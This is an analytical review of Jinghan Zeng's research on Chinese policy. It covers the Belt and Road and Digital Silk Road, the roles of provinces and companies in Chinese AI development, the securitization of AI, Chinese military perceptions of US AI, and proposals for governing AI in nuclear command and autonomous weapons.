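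The location of the projects is a more useful test of central direction. The 2015 guidelines named six economic corridors, so a centrally directed programme should have concentrated its projects there. The Scholar's Stage cites an analysis of 173 projects that found no significant link between the corridors and the projects, except in Pakistan. This is strong evidence that the published plan did not guide the projects, though they may have followed another strategy, such as one built around ports. The Pakistani exception suggests that Beijing can direct investment when it cares enough about a country.

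The case that the Belt and Road is a strategy would also be much stronger if Beijing regularly stopped profitable projects that harmed China's diplomacy. Jones and Zeng instead quote Chinese officials and policy scholars who complained that companies and agencies pursued their own interests and embarrassed the foreign ministry. Zeng allowed that Beijing might later centralize the initiative and give it clear priorities, but in 2019 he saw no sign of this.

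*Domestic politics of China's Belt and Road Initiative*, published by The Asan Forum, takes a middle position that may fit the evidence best. It argues that Xi launched the initiative for nationalist and strategic reasons, while bureaucracies and companies shaped what came of it. This view accommodates most of Zeng's evidence without denying that Xi had a strategic purpose.

### The Digital Silk Road

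Zeng later applied the idea to the digital branch of the Belt and Road. In *"Digital Silk Road" as a Slogan Instead of a Grand Strategy*, an article for the Journal of Contemporary China, Cheng and Zeng (2023) disagree with Hemmings (2020), who argued that the Belt and Road is a grand strategy and that its digital branch promotes Chinese companies, technical standards and a model of government.

The 2015 guidelines mentioned only an "Information Silk Road", which mostly meant optical cables and therefore work for state telecom firms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had almost no role in it. In July 2015 its director, Lu Wei, spoke in Brussels of a "digital Silk Road" that would include internet companies. His deputy gave a speech on it eleven days later, and the regulator promoted it again at its World Internet Conference that December. A 2016 national plan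 still used the cable version, but in May 2017 Xi adopted the regulator's term and extended it to AI, quantum computing and smart cities.

Companies then gave the slogan their own meanings. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, defined the Digital Silk Road as a route for global free trade, which suited the online trading platform it had started in 2016. Its founder, Jack Ma, called the platform "our own initiative" and said he hoped it could be part of the Belt and Road. The head of Tencent, whose business includes games and other digital entertainment, said that China's digital cultural products were the "new silk". The two companies also backed rival shopping sites in Southeast Asia. Alibaba took a stake of about $1 billion in Lazada, and Tencent invested in the parent company of Shopee.

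Cheng and Zeng conclude that the companies were not carrying out a plan from above, working together, or simply obeying the state. As evidence that they were not simply obeying, Cheng and Zeng cite the conflict between the government and the technology companies, including the government's decision in 2020 to stop the $34.5 billion share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. That episode shows that the two sides had different interests, but also that the government could overrule one of the country's most powerful companies when it chose to, which worries many foreign critics.

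The article is more convincing about motives than about effects. Alibaba and Tencent may care only about profit and still spread Chinese technology and standards, so a government could reasonably worry about the result without believing in a master plan. Oreglia and Zheng, in *The Digital Silk Road between National Rhetoric and Provincial Ambitions*, complain that most research discusses such long-term consequences without first establishing what the Digital Silk Road includes.

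Cheng and Zeng also found that the slogan could hurt the companies that used it. Using it in China did them little harm and helped them win state support, but as relations between China and the United States worsened, it strengthened suspicion abroad that they worked for the Chinese government.

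## From big data to artificial intelligence

Zeng had been studying digital technology in China for about seven years when he wrote about the Digital Silk Road. He began with big data, the huge collections of records that phones, websites, cameras and government offices produce. In *China's date with big data*, Zeng (2016) asked whether big data would strengthen or threaten authoritarian rule.

Since the Arab Spring, when protesters organized through social media, scholars had debated whether digital technology would help citizens overthrow dictators or help dictators control citizens. Zeng saw the Chinese government moving towards a "Big Brother 2.0" model, which used data to win people over as well as to coerce them. But he thought the debate had neglected what happens inside the state. Data could give some parts of the state more power over others, so a regime that embraced big data might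 weaken its own rule.

Outsiders see too little of how Chinese agencies handle data to know whether this has happened. The power that private companies gained is easier to see. Rogier Creemers (2023), who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, pointed out in his China Quarterly review of Zeng's later book on AI that companies hold the vast majority of the data on Chinese citizens that AI could use, and that the central authorities have struggled to get it.

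Also in 2016, Zeng and Jonna Nyman published an article on Chinese climate politics that used the idea of securitization, the presentation of an issue as a security threat. In 2017 he, Tim Stevens and Yaru Chen examined the Chinese debate about "internet sovereignty", Beijing's principle that each state should control the internet within its borders.

Zeng does not seem to have said why he turned to technology. He came closest in an interview for the London think tank Chatham House, Horton and Zeng's *Can China become the AI superpower?* (2021), where he described AI as the latest stage of an interest in electronic government that Chinese leaders have had since the 1980s, after the "Great Firewall" of internet censorship and then big data.

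### A gamble for the party

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to match the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. China's AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan (then about $22 billion) by 2020, 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the period from the plan to early 2020 as one of ambitious goals, substantial investment and minimal regulation.

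*Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng, 2020) treats AI as part of a package of digital tools that the party uses to improve public services and tighten control. In Guangzhou, for example, facial recognition and electronic signatures cut the time to register a business from three days to ten minutes. Police used software that predicts how a missing child would look years later and searches a database for the face. They were also working with AI companies to predict who might commit a crime, partly by tracking visits to shops that sell kitchen knives.

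He thought China had several advantages in developing such tools. It had 854 million internet users in 2019, against 312 million in the United States, and therefore far more data. Its laws put few obstacles in the way of facial recognition, and the public objected less. Zeng told Chatham House that privacy concerns in China were about companies, not the government. That is weak evidence that people accept state surveillance, since the government censors its critics.

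His emphasis on data has also become dated. He relied on the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued that once a country has enough computing power and engineers, the quantity of data becomes decisive. The United States later tried to slow China down by restricting advanced chips, and computing power turned out to be a serious constraint.

Zeng's main argument is that the party is gambling with its legitimacy. A booming AI industry would bring growth and popular support, but automation could put many people out of work. Cheng and Zeng (2023), in *Shaping AI's Future?*, cite an estimate that up to 100 million Chinese people may face a change of employment by 2030. AI therefore helps the security services keep order but may also create disorder for them to deal with. Zeng thought that China's rush increased the danger, and that more cautious countries might have an easier transition.

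The gamble is also ideological. Zeng suggests that very capable AI might one day predict markets well enough to make central planning efficient. If machines could then produce abundant goods without human labour, society might resemble the communism that Marx imagined. This would resolve the contradiction, discussed in Zeng's first book, between the party's communist goal and its quasi-capitalist economy.

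This is the most speculative part of the article, and he places it in the remote future. It is also hard to reconcile with his next article on AI, where he writes that China learned from Mao's era that central planning does not work, and that the AI plan's success depends on market competition. He could be right about both the present and the distant future, but he offers evidence only for the present.

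### Who drives Chinese AI

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, Zeng (2021) argued that the 2017 plan was largely a slogan, and that local governments and private companies did more to drive AI. He was responding to the many foreign analysts who took the plan as proof that Beijing was directing the whole country towards AI supremacy. His argument extended the explanation he and Jones had given for the Belt and Road.

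His best evidence is the order of events. In 2015 and 2016, 14 provinces announced 20 AI plans between them. All 14 issued more after July 2017, and many of the new plans continued or modified old ones. A province that relabelled its existing plan as a response to Beijing could get central support for something it already meant to do. Meanwhile, private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were developing AI for profit.

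The provinces also appear to have set their targets without coordination. Eleven provinces promised AI core industries worth a combined 344 billion yuan by 2020, more than double the target for all 31 provincial units. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual value in 2019 at only 57 billion. Provinces offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies to attract the same companies and engineers, and in 2018 at least eight provinces and cities held AI conferences, competing for the same famous entrepreneurs. Companies relabelled their products as AI. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake, a figure that mainly reflects how loosely people used the term "AI".

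That looseness also affects his count of provincial plans. His example from Guangdong is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing" announced in February 2016, when the central government already had an industrial policy for advanced manufacturing, Made in China 2025. Some of the early provincial plans may therefore have followed a different central policy. Zeng also told Chatham House in January 2021, the month the article appeared online, that provincial efforts before 2017 had been "minimal". That is hard to reconcile with his count unless most of the early plans led to little.

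Even within the central government, four agencies fought over AI policy. One commentator Zeng cites saw the 2017 plan as a bid for influence by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which gained an office to implement the plan. Zeng thinks Beijing tolerated the disorder because its first aim was economic growth, which local competition had delivered for decades.

Zeng combined this argument with his work on authoritarian governance and security in a short book, *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022). Reviewing the book, Creemers found the argument about local initiative convincing but thought Zeng was too tempted to treat policy as either top-down or bottom-up, when large Chinese policies often develop through "call and response" between the centre and the localities. Creemers also saw digital policy becoming more centralized and doubted how well the argument would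 last.

Zeng was largely right about the direction. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, dates a shift towards central coordination to 2022, when Beijing realized that local initiative was not meeting its goals. Bartley proposes a hybrid model in which the market and local governments still lead where growth is the main aim, while the party controls technologies it considers strategic, including AI and advanced chips. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticized local governments for reckless and duplicated investment in strategic industries, which suggests that the competition Zeng described was continuing but that Beijing was no longer willing to tolerate it.

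Scholars still disagree about how much the state directs AI in China. *State, Society, and Market* (2025) rejects the view that Chinese AI governance is monolithic and state-driven, whereas *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) places China's AI policy in a long tradition of state-led technological development.

### Making AI a security matter

If provinces and companies care mostly about money, Beijing needs a way to make them care about its larger goals. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that Beijing does this partly by presenting AI as a security issue.

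The process starts when a speaker with some authority, here the central government, describes an issue as a threat to something the audience wants to protect. In this case the danger is that China will fall behind or depend on foreign technology, which would threaten both the country and party rule. Xi has said that China must keep core AI technologies "firmly in our own hands". Such warnings draw on memories of the "century of humiliation", when foreign powers repeatedly defeated a technologically weaker China, and on fears about the rivalry with the United States.

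An audience then has to accept the claim, and Zeng identifies this audience as local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Once they accept it, the government can justify measures that would otherwise meet resistance. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), which studies the same process in the United States, calls the result "exceptional political and regulatory treatment".

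Acceptance is the hardest step to demonstrate. Provinces echoed Beijing, but Zeng himself says their enthusiasm for the AI slogan was often a political performance. They would have behaved much the same if they had only wanted the subsidies.

Zeng thought securitization helped Beijing persuade people at home but might seriously harm China's AI industry by making it nationalistic and inward-looking. In the book's account, as Creemers describes it, when Beijing calls AI a security matter, the United States and its allies start to treat Chinese technology the same way. Investors, entrepreneurs and skilled workers then become less willing to join Chinese AI ventures.

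Bartley reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that securitization appeared to be "proving effective". But most of his evidence shows that Beijing gained control, not that control improved the technology. In semiconductors, his own example, Made in China 2025 aimed for 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put it at about 30%.

The performance of Chinese models is a better test of the harm Zeng feared. In early 2025, the technical success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made many Americans fear that their country would lose its lead in AI. That success is hard to reconcile with the serious damage Zeng thought possible, at least in the quality of the best models. His 2021 claim that foreign analysts "vastly exaggerate" China's progress also looks dated.

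DeepSeek's success does not show that Bartley was right about the cause. The company is private, which fits Zeng's argument that entrepreneurs drive Chinese AI, and nobody can say how much better it would have done with unrestricted access to American chips.

### What Chinese military writers see in America

In 2021 Zeng wrote that global geopolitical factors were "largely irrelevant" to how Chinese AI developed. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) gives geopolitics a much larger role. The two do not directly conflict, since the earlier claim was about provinces and companies and the later study is about officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, but his emphasis had clearly changed.

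He returned to the database he had used for his study of legitimacy and selected every article with the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. He found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, with more than 800,000 characters in total. He reviewed each one and used text analysis software to count words. Ninety of the articles, or 64%, mentioned the United States, and the texts named it more often than all other countries combined.

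The first article in Zeng's collection, from 1988, was about software to support managers' decisions and urged China to study American progress. Few others followed until 2015. In late 2014 the US defence secretary announced the "Third Offset", a strategy to keep America's military lead through new technology. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. The most cited article in the collection explains how AlphaGo works and what an army might do with such a system. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because war may not leave it enough time.

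Zeng concludes that Chinese strategists both feared and admired the United States. They measured their progress against it and treated it as a model, and he says the 2017 plan quickly followed the American example. While many in Washington thought China was winning, the Chinese writers mostly discussed how to catch up. Some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in practical uses of AI.

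Because the study searched titles for two words, it misses articles on drone swarms or autonomous weapons whose titles contain neither. It also covers only open publications, which excludes internal military documents, and Zeng notes that the articles do not represent the military's official position. He also acknowledges that people who write about military AI tend to favour it. Some of them work for defence companies and have a reason to say that China is behind, because the remedy is more money for their work. The study therefore cannot easily separate real anxiety from lobbying. A few writers resisted the general enthusiasm, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

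### ChatGPT, the AI race and extinction

The military study's data end in 2022, the year the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) describes the security dilemma that followed, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe and respond in kind. ChatGPT made the Chinese government afraid of losing the technological competition and raised fears for ideological and regime security. The government responded by regulating generative AI, which produces text and images, while pushing Chinese companies to advance. DeepSeek's success then caused anxiety in the United States and intensified the race.

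ChatGPT is an odd starting point for a security dilemma, because a company released it for its own reasons and not to defend the United States. American limits on chip exports fit the concept better, since Washington imposed them for its own security and gave Beijing more reason to want independence. The article is more persuasive about the party's particular fears. A chatbot that answers political questions freely would worry a party that controls political speech even if the two countries were on good terms.

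Zeng writes only briefly about human extinction. In the military study he agrees with the AI experts who compare AI to nuclear weapons as an existential threat to humankind, but he does not argue for this himself. He is mostly concerned with what states may do with AI. He writes that making AI part of nuclear weapon systems, where it already has many uses, brings extinction a step closer, though he thought it unlikely that any state would soon let AI decide on a launch.

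Zeng also argues that a state trying to win the AI race may cut short the testing of a weapon and neglect safety research. If this seems to work, other states will copy it, and the first state will lose its advantage while everyone faces more danger. He wants nuclear states to agree on rules for AI in nuclear command and control, and he wants treaties to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. He also wants both governments to stop treating AI as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

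Zeng finds fault with both the United States and China on the global governance of AI. He criticizes initiatives such as the AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon launched in 2020, as tools for defeating China. He calls China's repeated appeals for regulation progressive but asks how far its actions will match them. Cheng and Zeng had attributed these appeals partly to ambition. The rules of the world economy were decades old when China became powerful, but the rules for AI are still unsettled, so China has a chance to help write them. Cheng and Zeng thought geopolitics left it little room to do so, though.

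In August 2025 he made the case in a newspaper column, *China's call for global AI governance is loud and clear*, in which he asked whether the United States was listening. Xi called for a "just and equitable system" of global governance at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) responded that China had never lacked rhetoric and urged democracies to organize a response.

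Zeng advises Washington to lead by example. Because Chinese strategists study and often copy American policy, he argues, good American practices, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, could spread to China. This advice depends on Chinese admiration for the United States, which he documented only up to 2022, when Chinese writers saw their country as well behind. They may be less inclined to copy the United States now that China has had its own success with DeepSeek.
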